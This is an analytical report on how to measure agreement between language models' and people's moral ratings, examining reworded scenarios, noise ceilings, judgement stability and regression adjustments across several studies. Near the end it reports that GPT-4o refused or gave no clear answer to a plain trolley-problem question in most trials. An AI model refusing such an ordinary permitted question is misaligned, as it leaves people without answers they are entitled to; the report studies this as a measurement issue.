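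Start with the mean. If a share *p* of participants repaired the reworded sentence and rated it like the original (3.05 on average), while everyone else averaged 0, then

$$p \times 3.05 + (1-p) \times 0 = 0.80$$

which gives *p* = 0.80/3.05, or about 26%. So roughly a quarter of the participants could have rated the wrong scenario, with no moral leaning either way among the rest, and the result would be the "slightly good" average that the study reports.

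The standard deviation is some help in narrowing this down. Ratings of the original had a standard deviation of 1.37. If σ is the standard deviation among the participants who didn't repair the sentence, the whole group should have

$$SD^2 = p \times 1.37^2 + (1-p) \times \sigma^2 + p(1-p) \times 3.05^2$$

The last term is there because the two groups have different averages. If everyone who didn't repair the sentence had clicked exactly 0, σ would be 0 and the overall standard deviation would be 1.51. The actual figure is 2.14, so that version of the mixture is wrong. The mixture does fit if those people averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.76, but many other mixtures fit too. All four in the next table give a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 2.14, to two decimal places.

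| Share who repair the sentence | What everyone else does (mean, standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 26% | 74% have no common leaning (0, 1.76) |
| None | 60% approve of protecting the tree (2.20, 1.28); 40% side with the kitten (−1.30, 1.28) |
| 40% | 60% mildly disapprove (−0.70, 0.87) |
| 15% | 45% read it literally and disagree (0.76, 2.41); 10% take it as a joke and click at random (0, 2.58); 30% click the midpoint (0, 0) |

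In the second row, everyone understood the sentence but disagreed about whether the act was wrong, which the average doesn't show. In the third row, the people who judged the sentence as written thought the act was slightly wrong, and the average is positive only because other people judged something else. If people who repair the sentence rate it like the original, the share who did so could be anywhere from zero to about 42% and still fit both published figures. With a higher share, the ratings would have to be more spread out than they were.

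These differences also affect how to interpret the model's answer. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.61 misses the human target by the same amount in every row. In the third row, it is close to the typical answer of 40% of the participants, who may have made the same mistake as the model. In the second row, the model gave a high rating to an act that four in ten people thought was wrong, and no similar group of participants gave a rating close to the model's.

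Schröder and colleagues have posted the individual ratings online, and a chart of them could rule out some of these mixtures. For example, many ratings of exactly 0 would count against the second row. But the ratings can't show why someone chose a 3. A participant who misread the sentence and one who is very fond of trees would give the same rating, and a researcher could only tell them apart by asking what they thought had happened.

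## How stable must people's answers be to serve as a target?

Dillion and colleagues think that models did badly on the reworded scenarios largely because people's judgements of those scenarios were unstable. If that's right, a model could fail to match people's answers without having misjudged anything. But "unstable" can mean four things, and recruiting more participants helps with only some of them.

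| Kind of instability | Example | Do more participants help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the average | The sample happens to include a few unusually harsh raters | Yes |
| One person answers differently on another day | Someone rates an act 2 this week and −1 the next | Yes for the average, no for predicting that person |
| People disagree about a situation they all understand | Half the sample approves of eating a steak and half condemns it | No, they only measure the disagreement more precisely |
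| People judge different situations | Some picture a kitten stuck in a tree, others a tree under attack | No, the researcher has to change the sentence |

The standard deviation of people's answers mixes all four. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that response variability reflects both sampling noise and genuine disagreement.

### Random error in an average

Random error is the easiest kind to measure. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and *n* is the number of people, the standard error of the average is

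$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants. It estimates how much the average would typically vary if a researcher repeated the study with new samples of the same size. Halving it takes four times as many people. For the rescued tree, the standard deviation was 2.14. If half of the 374 participants rated each version, the standard error is 2.14/√187, or 0.16. The 95% confidence interval around the average of 0.80 then runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

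Whether 0.16 is a lot depends on how far apart the scenarios are. If the averages for different scenarios only differed by a tenth of a point, an error of 0.16 would scramble their order. Reliability captures this. It is the share of the variance between scenario averages that isn't random error:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{average } SE^2}{\text{variance of the scenario averages}}$$

A researcher with the individual ratings can also estimate it by splitting the participants randomly into two halves, averaging each half's ratings for every scenario, and correlating the two lists. The split-half correlation $r_h$ is too low, because each half contains only half of the people. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

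$$R = \frac{2r_h}{1+r_h}$$

Dillion and colleagues ran a related check on their 144 scenarios. Over 1,000 random splits, the averages from the two halves differed by 0.23 points on average. They conclude that a model error significantly greater than zero isn't enough to show a meaningful failure, since two groups of people also differ from each other. This is fair, and almost true by definition, because absolute differences average zero only if every pair is identical. But 0.23 points is small compared with GPT-4o-mini's average error of 2.78 on the reworded scenarios in the first study.

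Reliability also determines the noise ceiling. Even a model that knew the true average for every scenario would be compared with averages that contain some error, so its expected correlation with them would be √*R* rather than 1. The same reasoning gives a correction for an observed correlation between people and a model:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{people}} \times R_{\text{model}}}}$$

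### The noise ceiling for the reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, but their table of averages and standard deviations is enough to estimate one. This report's author calculated the figures below from that table, again assuming 187 raters per version.

| | 30 originals | 30 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of people's answers | 1.58 | 2.23 |
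| Typical standard error | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation of the 30 averages | 2.94 | 1.29 |
| Reliability | .998 | .984 |
| Noise ceiling | .999 | .992 |

For the rewordings, the average squared standard error is 0.027 and the variance of the averages is 1.667, so the reliability is 1 − 0.027/1.667, or .984. A perfect model could have reached a correlation of about .99. The four real models reached between .46 and .64, and correcting these figures for error in the human averages raises them by less than .01. (Error in the model ratings matters little either, at least for GPT-4o-mini. Its ten answers to each reworded scenario had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, and averaging them shrinks the error further.)

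Dillion and colleagues are right that averages become less precise as answers spread out, but here the standard error rises only from 0.12 to 0.16. Random error would limit a perfect model to about .63 only if each scenario had just two raters.

The calculation doesn't depend much on its assumptions. If the participants had split 150 to 224, the reliability for the smaller group would still be .98. The formula also doesn't account for the same people rating all 30 scenarios in a version. If a sample happens to contain harsh raters, all 30 averages drop together. That doesn't affect a correlation, so the real ceiling may be slightly higher.

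The number of scenarios is a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of people. With 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is roughly .21 to .75 for a correlation of .53, and .36 to .81 for Llama's .64. Narrowing these intervals would take more scenarios rather than more participants. Even their upper ends are well below .99.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how well a single human answer would do. If a researcher picked one random person's rating for each scenario, using a different person each time, the ratings for the originals would have an expected correlation of .88 with the true averages. All four models did much better than that. For the rewordings, the expected correlation is .49, so GPT-4o-mini (.53) did about as well as one random answer per scenario. This weakens the idea that the models were strikingly unlike people, but a model meant to replace a whole sample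 needs to do better than one person per scenario. A researcher can get closer to the true average by averaging more people's ratings, but asking GPT-4o-mini the same question again helps little because it mostly gives the same wrong answer.

The human target for the rescued tree is precise, but it may be meaningless if enough participants rated the ordinary kitten rescue instead. A larger sample would make the 0.80 more precise but no better as a measure of what people think about rescuing trees from kittens.

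### Averages crowded into the middle

A second statistical effect, range restriction, does explain part of the fall in the correlations. In the original scenarios, good acts averaged 2.99 and bad acts −2.75, but 28 of the 30 reworded scenarios averaged between −2 and 2. A correlation depends on how large a model's errors are relative to the distance between these averages, so it drops when the averages move closer together, even if the errors stay the same size.

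If a model's errors are unrelated to the true averages, its expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the averages and $\sigma_E$ that of the errors. With errors of one point, a model would score .95 on the originals ($\sigma_T$ = 2.94) and .79 on the rewordings ($\sigma_T$ = 1.29). It would look much worse without having made any larger mistakes.

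The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much range restriction affected the real models. A correlation of .99 on the originals implies errors of about 0.42 points, after allowing for a model that stretches or shrinks the scale. Errors of that size would give a correlation of about .95 on the rewordings. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of .97 on the originals, so range restriction alone would lower it to about .87.

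These estimates may be too favorable to the models, because they assume that the straight line that fits the extreme scenarios also holds in the middle, where the originals provide no evidence. A cruder comparison avoids this assumption by using a rule that answers 1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one. Although the rule's ability stays the same, its correlation with people falls from .99 on the originals to .85 on the rewordings (where it answers 0 for the one scenario with an average of exactly 0).

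Range restriction can therefore plausibly account for a fall to between .85 and .95, but not for one to between .46 and .64. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's average absolute error tripled, since that measure isn't divided by the spread of the scenarios. The model gave worse answers, at least as measured against these averages.

### The same person a week later

Random error in an average comes partly from who is in the sample and partly from people sometimes giving different answers to the same question. Psychologists measure the second part with a test-retest correlation, which compares people's ratings of the same scenario on two occasions.

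Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured the stability of people's answers to six sacrificial dilemmas, in which a character can save five people by causing one person's death. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate from 1 to 7 whether the character should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The test-retest correlation ranged from .55 to .74 and averaged .66. For a typical dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, by about two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

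Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that Helzer and colleagues had also found a correlation of .66, for yes/no answers to five dilemmas. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over all five dilemmas, which should be steadier than single answers. The teams also interpret the figure differently. Helzer and colleagues described the judgements as highly consistent, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a researcher who used one dilemma to sort people into moral types would classify about one in seven differently a week later.

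The evidence is mostly against these people having thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons. A considered change of mind ought to last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again in a third. Participants who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about 17% of the changes.

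In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that answers to dilemmas of this kind and answers to items from two questionnaires about general moral views were similarly stable on three different measures. The dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another, which might have made answers to them unusually unstable.

Average moral ratings can still be stable when individual people's answers are not, because in a large sample some people happen to be harsher than usual on the day and others more lenient, and most of this cancels out. If the test-retest correlation is .66, about a third of the variance in people's answers comes from changes between occasions. For the reworded scenarios, which have an average standard deviation of 2.23, each person's rating would then vary by about 2.23 × √0.34, or 1.3 points, from one occasion to another. (The .66 comes from the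 dilemmas, and the true figure for odd sentences could well be lower.) The 2.23 already includes that variation, so the standard error of 0.16 does too.

Averaging over participants doesn't cancel out a change in their answers if everyone moves in the same direction. For example, a news story about a released prisoner who commits another crime might make a whole sample rate campaigns to release prisoners more harshly. More participants on the same day wouldn't fix that, so the researcher would have to collect ratings on several days.

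### Stable people who disagree

Some scenarios get much steadier answers than others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They measured stability as how often each person made their own more common choice. In their larger study, with 82 participants, stability was at least 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% for controversial pairs.

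In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people appeared to simplify their decision rule over time, while others seemed erratic. Models trained on a person's choices had error rates 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones. This instability seriously limits models of individuals. It matters less for a model of the average, though neither team tested whether the average was stable.

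The kidney studies also show how to distinguish disagreement between people from changes within each person. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, choices on one controversial pair split 53% to 47%. Everyone choosing at random could also produce a nearly even split, but someone who chose at random 20 times would make their more common choice only about 59% of the time. Participants made theirs 86% of the time on average, so most of them had fairly settled views that differed from person to person.

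For a scenario like this, the average is a poor summary however precisely a researcher measures it. The first thing to do is plot the answers and look for more than one peak. A common numerical check is the bimodality coefficient,

$$b = \frac{s^2 + 1}{k}$$

where *s* is the skewness and *k* the kurtosis. To get these, subtract the mean from every answer, divide by the standard deviation, and average the third powers for *s* and the fourth powers for *k*. An even spread of answers along a continuous scale gives 5/9, or about .56, and higher values suggest two peaks. A bell curve gives .33. If half the sample answers −3 and the other half 3, then *s* is 0, *k* is 1 and *b* is 1, the maximum.

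The coefficient can mislead, though. If 90% of people rate an act 4 and the other 10% rate it 3, *b* is also 1, although few people would call that a moral controversy. Hartigan's dip test avoids this problem by measuring how far the answers are from the closest single-peaked distribution. But it was designed for continuous data, and whole-number ratings can produce false alarms because the answers clump at each number.

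Ratings with a single peak can still come from two groups of participants. If the groups are equally large and their ratings are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, two peaks appear only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. A researcher could therefore miss a group of participants who misread a sentence if their ratings overlapped enough with everyone else's.

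When people disagree, a researcher can score a model against the whole distribution of answers. Dillion and colleagues use several measures, including total variation distance. This is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each rating, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.54 when they asked GPT-5 for its own rating 500 times per scenario and treated the answers as a simulated sample. It fell to 0.27 when they asked GPT-5 to estimate what share of people would choose each rating.

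The distribution of people's answers is a better target for contested items, but it doesn't help with confusing ones. If 40% of people misread the sentence and rate a different act, a model has to reproduce their mistake to match the distribution perfectly.

### Disagreement that clearer wording removes

If people are judging different situations, their answers should converge when the researcher removes the ambiguity. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer some evidence of this from a different task. They independently classified 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies, using the same written rules and without discussing hard cases. They also gave the texts and rules to 13 language models and 165 online workers.

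The models disagreed with each other more on texts that the three human coders disagreed about. Random slips would be scattered across the texts, so this clustering suggests that something about particular texts or rules caused the disagreement. The texts weren't necessarily ambiguous, because a text can have one correct classification that is hard to find. But when the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. Adding a hundred more coders under the old rules would only have given a more precise estimate of how often coders disagreed.

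Moral scenarios differ from classification tasks because people can disagree about right and wrong even when the wording is unambiguous. A clearer sentence about releasing "rightfully convicted" prisoners, perhaps one saying that they committed the crimes, might reduce the spread of the ratings but probably would not eliminate it. The remaining spread would be better evidence of moral disagreement than the current standard deviation of 2.93.

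### Would a second sample give the same averages?

The most direct way to test whether people's ratings are stable is to ask a new group to rate the same odd sentences and compare the averages. Splitting one sample in half is a weaker test because both halves come from the same recruitment platform, read the same instructions and take part at around the same time.

Only half of the necessary data, the ratings from Schröder and colleagues, is public. Dillion and colleagues collected new ratings of the same scenarios, but their paper gives only summary figures, with no separate averages or link to the ratings.

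The 0.23-point gap between random halves in the second study is about what chance would produce with 90 raters per scenario. In a successful replication with 90 raters for each reworded scenario, the averages from the two studies should correlate at about .98 and typically differ by about 0.2 points. Much larger differences would mean that the target depends on who the participants are or how the researcher asks.

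The summary figures give one reason to doubt that people's answers are stable, because ratings varied less in the second study than in the first. The average standard deviation fell from 2.23 to 1.66 for the reworded scenarios and from 1.58 to 1.30 for the originals. With this many ratings, chance is a very unlikely explanation for differences of that size. The second study used a different platform and a sample chosen to represent the American population, and its participants also rated how clear each scenario was, which may have made them read more carefully. Any of these could have reduced the spread. The average ratings may still have stayed the same, since the spread can shrink without changing the average.

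Even a correlation of .98 between two samples' average answers would rule out only some problems with the target. If a quarter of readers reliably mistake the rescued tree for a rescued kitten, they will do so in both samples, and both averages will be wrong by the same amount.

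## Did confusing wording cause the disagreement?

Random error in people's averages is far too small to explain why models did so badly on the reworded scenarios. Dillion and colleagues instead blame confusing wording. As evidence, they report that models made larger errors on scenarios that people found confusing and did well on a new set of rewordings that people found clear.

Three of the new study's eight authors, Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray, also wrote the 2023 article that Schröder and colleagues set out to challenge, so they are partly defending their own result. That's no reason to dismiss the new study, but both teams' test sentences deserve a close look, because each team wrote its own and had a stake in how models would do on them.

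### Two sets of rewordings

Dillion and colleagues recruited 727 Americans to rate scenarios from a pool of 204. The pool contained 72 of the scenarios from the 2023 article, 72 new rewordings of them, and the 30 originals and 30 rewordings from the first study. The new rewordings also change the meaning, for example by varying whether the act helps or harms someone, whether it is intentional, and how vulnerable the other person is. Below, "2025 rewordings" refers to the 30 from the first study and "2026 rewordings" to the 72 new ones.

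Participants rated how ethical each act was and how confusing they found the scenario.

| Scenarios | Number | Average confusion | Average standard deviation of moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals in the 2026 set | 72 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 2026 rewordings | 72 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Originals in the 2025 set | 30 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 2025 rewordings | 30 | 2.70 | 1.66 |

The 2025 rewordings stand out on both measures, and the differences are much too large to be due to chance. The 2026 rewordings are nearly as clear as the originals.

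Models also did nearly as well on the 2026 rewordings as on the originals. The "typical miss" in the next table is again the square root of the mean squared error.

| Model | Correlation, 72 originals | Correlation, 2026 rewordings | Typical miss, originals | Typical miss, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
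| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Averaged over the four models, the absolute error was 0.08 points higher on the 2026 rewordings than on their originals (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20), compared with 1.08 points higher on the 2025 rewordings. Dillion and colleagues conclude that the poor results on the older sentences were "likely attributable in large part" to unstable human judgements of confusing scenarios.

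### How confusing is 2.70?

The paper prints the confusion question given to the models, but not the one given to participants. The models were asked to rate how confusing people would find the wording, from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7 (extremely confusing). If participants used the same scale, their average of 2.70 is well below the midpoint of 4. People found the 2025 rewordings more confusing than ordinary sentences, but not very confusing on the whole.

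The average could still hide a few very bad sentences. The paper gives no ratings for individual scenarios, but its *t*-values and degrees of freedom imply that the average ratings of the 30 rewordings had a standard deviation of about 1.06, compared with less than 0.2 for the originals (the report author's own calculation). If those averages roughly followed a bell curve, about three of the 30 rewordings would be above the midpoint. So a few rewordings were probably baffling, while many others were only a bit odd.

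The average rating can also hide a minority of baffled participants. If 28% of participants chose 7 for a scenario and everyone else chose 1, the average would also be about 2.70. The ratings also don't capture anyone who misread "shave" as "shame" without noticing.

Dillion and colleagues write that moral judgements were least stable for the most confusing scenarios. There is such a tendency, but it is not strong. Across the 204 scenarios, confusion had a correlation of .38 with the spread of people's ratings, so it accounts for about 14% of the differences in spread. Most of the differences must come from something else, and moral disagreement is an obvious candidate.

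Model errors were larger on more confusing scenarios. In a regression on all 816 errors (four models on 204 scenarios), each extra point of confusion was associated with 0.55 points of extra error. Each extra point in the standard deviation of people's ratings was associated with 1.04 points. With both in the same regression, the figures fell to 0.43 and 0.69, still clearly above zero. The analysis seems to treat the 816 errors as independent, which overstates the precision, because four models' errors on the same sentence aren't four separate pieces of evidence. But the association is strong enough to survive a correction for that.

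### What happens to the gap after adjustment

An association across all 204 scenarios doesn't establish that confusion produced the gap between the 2025 rewordings and their originals. Dillion and colleagues test that with a second regression, which uses the 30 pairs. For each pair *i*, they calculate how much larger the models' error was on the rewording than on the original, $D_i$. The regression then has the form

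$$D_i = a + b\,C_i + c\,V_i + e_i$$

where $C_i$ is the rise in confusion from the original to the rewording, $V_i$ is the rise in the standard deviation of people's ratings, and $e_i$ is whatever is left over. The number that matters is *a*. It estimates how much extra error the models would make on a rewording that was no more confusing than its original and divided people no more.

| What the regression accounts for | Extra error (*a*) | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
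|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 | < .001 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 | .032 |
| Confusion and response variability | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 | .180 |

Adjusting for confusion removes about two fifths of the gap. The rest remains statistically significant until the second adjustment. Dillion and colleagues treat this as one of two main reasons for their conclusion.

The remaining gap isn't significantly different from zero, but this is weak evidence that confusion and variability explain the disagreement, because the gap may still be large. The interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, and its upper end equals the gap before any adjustment. So the data are compatible with confusion and variability explaining all of the original gap or none of it. If the true remaining gap were half a point, a test with this much uncertainty would detect it only about three times in ten.

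The regression estimates what happens when confusion doesn't rise. That estimate is uncertain partly because there are just 30 pairs, and partly because probably only a few of them had no rise. Confusion rose by 1.25 points on average, so the estimate is based mostly on pairs where the rise was some way above zero.

### Confusion is a result of the rewording

A larger sample of scenarios would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't remove the bias that controlling for confusion can introduce. The rewording introduced the confusion and also changed what the sentences mean. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that political scientists often distort an estimated effect by controlling for a variable that the experimental manipulation may have changed. Confusion and the spread of the ratings are both variables of this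 kind.

To see how this could mislead, suppose a model ignores every edit. People rate all the original acts 3 and the model rates them 3.5, so its error is 0.5. Half of the rewordings are as clear as the originals, and people's average drops to 2. The other half are two points more confusing, and people's average drops to 0. The model still answers 3.5, so its error rises by 1 point on the clear rewordings and 3 on the confusing ones.

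| Rewordings | Rise in confusion | People's new average | Model's rating | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear half | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Confusing half | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |

Adjusting for confusion halves the average extra error from 2 to 1, even though the model did not respond to any of the edits.

Whether that answer is right depends on why people's average fell to 0. If they gave up and clicked the midpoint, 0 isn't a moral judgement and the adjustment correctly discounts it. If they found the sentence odd, worked out what it meant and decided that the act was neither good nor bad, 0 is a valid target and the adjustment has hidden a real failure. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same numbers in both.

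The second case is plausible. Looking for the key to someone else's briefcase is stranger than looking for its owner, so people might well rate it as more confusing to read about. It may also be harder for a model, if models learn from text in which people who find expensive briefcases look for the owner. Unfamiliarity would then cause both the confusion and the error, and adjusting for confusion would remove part of the failure that Schröder and colleagues wanted to measure.

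The adjustment might instead remove too little. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when researchers measure a control variable imperfectly, part of its influence remains and can look like a separate effect. If some people misread a sentence without noticing, confusion ratings measure misunderstanding imperfectly, and the remaining 0.63 might shrink further with a better measure. So the adjusted figure could be too low or too high, and I doubt anyone can tell which from the published results.

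The adjustment for response variability is harder to defend than the one for confusion. Dillion and colleagues use it partly to allow for random error in people's averages. But with about 90 raters per scenario, the wider spread of the 2025 rewordings should add only about 0.03 points to even a perfect model's average error, so nearly all of what the adjustment removes must be something other than sampling noise. Some of it may come from people picturing different events, but some may come from people disagreeing about right and wrong, and a model that does worse on contested acts has a real weakness.

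They acknowledge this, writing that the result fits with unstable stimuli but "does not exclude difficulty-related model degradation". They also call the models' trouble with high-variability scenarios an important limitation that needs more study. They are less careful in the abstract, where they present clear scenarios as something that "boosts model alignment", which is a causal claim. The study compares different sentences, but supporting that claim would require making the confusing sentences clearer without changing what happens in them, and finding that the models' errors shrink.

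### Were the 2026 rewordings easier?

The better evidence for Dillion and colleagues is the performance on their own rewordings. The lack of a significant gap is informative here because the interval is narrow. Averaged over the four models, the extra error is unlikely to be much above 0.2 points.

GPT-4o-mini gives the sharpest contrast, since both teams tested it. Its mean squared error on the original scenarios was similar, at 1.00 in the first study (calculated from the published averages) and 1.32 in the second. On rewordings, it was 9.06 in the first study and 1.43 in the second. The studies used different prompts and participants, but it's hard to believe that this changed the error sixfold on the rewordings and hardly at all on the originals. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fail whenever someone edits a familiar moral scenario, so the 2025 result must have another cause.

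But the newer set of rewordings may have been easier than the older set for at least three reasons other than clarity.

The changes involved harm, help, intention and vulnerability, which are close to the features the 2023 article named when it suggested that morality might be an easy case for language models. Adding a vulnerable victim to a sentence makes its moral significance obvious in a way that swapping "owner" for "key" does not.

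How much of the sentence changed also matters. Schröder and colleagues predicted failures when a rewording keeps nearly all the original tokens, so a rewording that changes half the words would be a poor test of that prediction, even though it would be a fair test of moral judgement. The 2026 paper doesn't print the full list of rewordings, so readers can't check how small the edits were.

A third possible difference is where people's ratings ended up. The 2025 rewordings all moved people's average rating closer to zero, where GPT-4o-mini is especially inaccurate because it tends to give extreme ratings. If the 2026 rewordings mostly turned clearly good acts into clearly bad ones, or the reverse, that tendency would have caused little error.

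It would help to know the baseline correlation that a model would get by matching people perfectly on the originals and ignoring the edits. It was .54 for the 2025 set, but Dillion and colleagues don't report it for theirs. If it was low or negative, then correlations of .89 to .95 are impressive. If many of the edits only made a bad act somewhat worse, a model could have scored well while mostly ignoring the edits.

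The result is still useful. The models tracked people's judgements across 72 clear, altered scenarios, and Qwen-3-32B's typical miss of 0.78 points is respectable. Dillion and colleagues are also fairly modest about how far the result extends. They tested numerical ratings rather than explanations or decisions, used prompts chosen to bring out the models' abilities, and did not test changes to formatting or wording designed to cause errors.

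Models and people can also agree on a moral rating but interpret the act differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across these versions in the same order as people did, but rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile. In four of the five models, attributing a competitive motive was also less closely related to the judgement of character than it was in people. Moral ratings alone would not have shown these differences.

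### Sorting the 30 sentences

If confusing sentences caused the disagreement, models should do much better on the 2025 rewordings that make sense. Readers can check this for GPT-4o-mini, the only model whose rating Schröder and colleagues print for each sentence.

The report author sorted the rewordings below by their wording alone, ignoring the ratings. The sort wasn't blind, because earlier sections had already discussed some of the errors. A rewording is absurd if it describes something that couldn't happen or that people practically never do. It is doubtful if the event is possible but a word doesn't fit, a needed detail is missing or the edit leaves the sentence with little point. The rest are ordinary, meaning only that a reader can tell what happened and that it could happen. The numbers in brackets are GPT-4o-mini's errors.

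| Group | Rewordings |
|---|---|
| Absurd (6) | Stops his wife leaving earth or meeting aliens (3.61); closes the elevator on an elderly mosquito (4.50); removes pepperoni pizza from a dead body (2.08); lashes a pony with a blade of grass (2.46); offers to help a neighbour paint his dog (2.54); rescues a tree from an injured kitten (2.81) |
| Doubtful (7) | Cuts off an elder's beard to shave him (4.30); drives a second out of their way for a friend (0.75); lays off surrendering enemy troops (3.65); helps a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection (1.84); uses federal taxes to build an extension on his city (3.62); leaves children in the car for two seconds to have a drink (1.78); runs on the marathon course in order to win (5.12) |
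| Ordinary (17) | Pays off debts before buying food for their children (4.13); takes a wounded combatant's hand to gain information (1.43); houses a sister's children because she is too lenient (1.87); copies a classmate's notes about an exam (1.10); turns down a job with a cancer-treatment company on principle (2.37); finds a briefcase and looks for its key (4.21); gives away his coat when it is warm (2.09); sets traps for rats (2.83); offers to pay the debts of a friend who had to pay hush money (2.71); shaves their leg on learning of a partner's cancer (2.44); shakes a crying baby doll until it breaks (1.84); spreads a false rumour that a colleague used to be a teacher (1.53); misses the start of their own wedding to jump-start a colleague's car (2.64); tells a shop owner that she gave too little change (2.46); shields their money from falling debris (3.85); volunteers at a fallout shelter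 (1.61); campaigns to release rightfully convicted prisoners (5.16) |

The averages for the three groups are surprisingly close.

| Group | Model's average error, originals | Model's average error, rewordings | People's average standard deviation, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 0.96 | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| Doubtful | 0.88 | 3.01 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 2.60 | 2.16 |

GPT-4o-mini's average error is 3.00 on the six absurd sentences and 2.72 on the other 24. If the doubtful sentences are also counted as absurd, the averages are 3.00 and 2.60. Leaving out all 13 absurd or doubtful sentences would reduce the extra error caused by rewording from 1.89 points to 1.73.

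Six sentences are too few to measure the effect of absurdity precisely, and the true difference between absurd and other sentences could be more than a point. Readers will also disagree with some of the classifications. For example, giving away a coat on a warm day could easily count as doubtful. But however the rewordings are sorted, the model did worse on them than on the originals. Its average error on the originals was 0.89, and only one of the 30 rewordings, the one-second detour, had a smaller error.

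GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed too little between the original ordinary sentences and their rewordings. Across those 17 pairs, people's average rating changed by 2.05 points, while the model's changed by 0.51. The model rated paying off debts before buying food for one's children slightly higher than paying them off before buying things for oneself.

The model can make a large error without misreading the sentence. In 22 of the 30 pairs, people's average rating didn't cross zero, and GPT-4o-mini still missed by 2.2 points on average, usually because it gave a near-extreme rating to an act that people thought was mildly good or mildly bad. A model that understood every word but tended to give extreme ratings would make some of the same errors. That tendency doesn't explain the cases of the briefcase key and the prisoners, where the model rated an act highly ethical and people on average thought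 it somewhat wrong.

The same data offer Dillion and colleagues some support. Across the 30 rewordings, GPT-4o-mini's error correlates at .46 with the standard deviation of people's ratings, so the model tended to do worse where people's answers varied more. But answers varied most on the item about rightfully convicted prisoners, which is probably contested. Ratings also varied far more on the ordinary rewordings, with an average standard deviation of 2.16, than on all 30 originals, which averaged 1.58, so people can evidently give widely different answers to sentences that aren't absurd.

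Confusing wording probably explains some of the pooled gap of 1.08 points, though the adjustment can't show how much. It doesn't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's errors in the first study. The sort doesn't show whether the same is true of GPT-5 or Qwen-3-32B, which may do well on the briefcase and the prisoners and err mainly on the mosquito. Dillion and colleagues have the model ratings needed to settle this. They also have participants' own confusion ratings for all 30 sentences, which would be a better basis for sorting them than one author's judgement.

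## How can a test separate a failing model from an unclear scenario?

Neither set of rewordings can settle the dispute, because the 2025 set mixed changes of meaning with confusing wording and the 2026 set may have been easier for other reasons. A better test would vary meaning and clarity separately. Its designers would also have to say which claim about the model they are testing, because a wrong answer can be strong evidence against one claim and very weak evidence against another.

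### Six possible results

The table sorts the possible results by how people took the scenario and whether the model matched their average rating.

| | Model matches | Model misses |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the scenario and mostly agree | Counts in the model's favour, but only a little if a crude rule would match too | The model is wrong about people, provided that it answered the question |
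| People understand it and disagree | Shows little, because few people may hold the average view | Unclear until the researcher also compares the spread of answers |
| People are confused | May be luck, such as a habit of answering near zero | Has several explanations, and only some are failures of the model |

A model's disagreement with people is easiest to interpret when people understand the scenario and agree with each other about it. Even then, the researcher has to check that the model gave a moral judgement. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so it kills one person instead of five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" and got a yes only 14% of the time. But 69% of the responses were refusals or gave no clear answer, so the low rate doesn't establish that the model objected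 to sacrificing one person. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99% of the answers were yes. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had said yes to the original question 30% of the time, so answers from a single day can also mislead.

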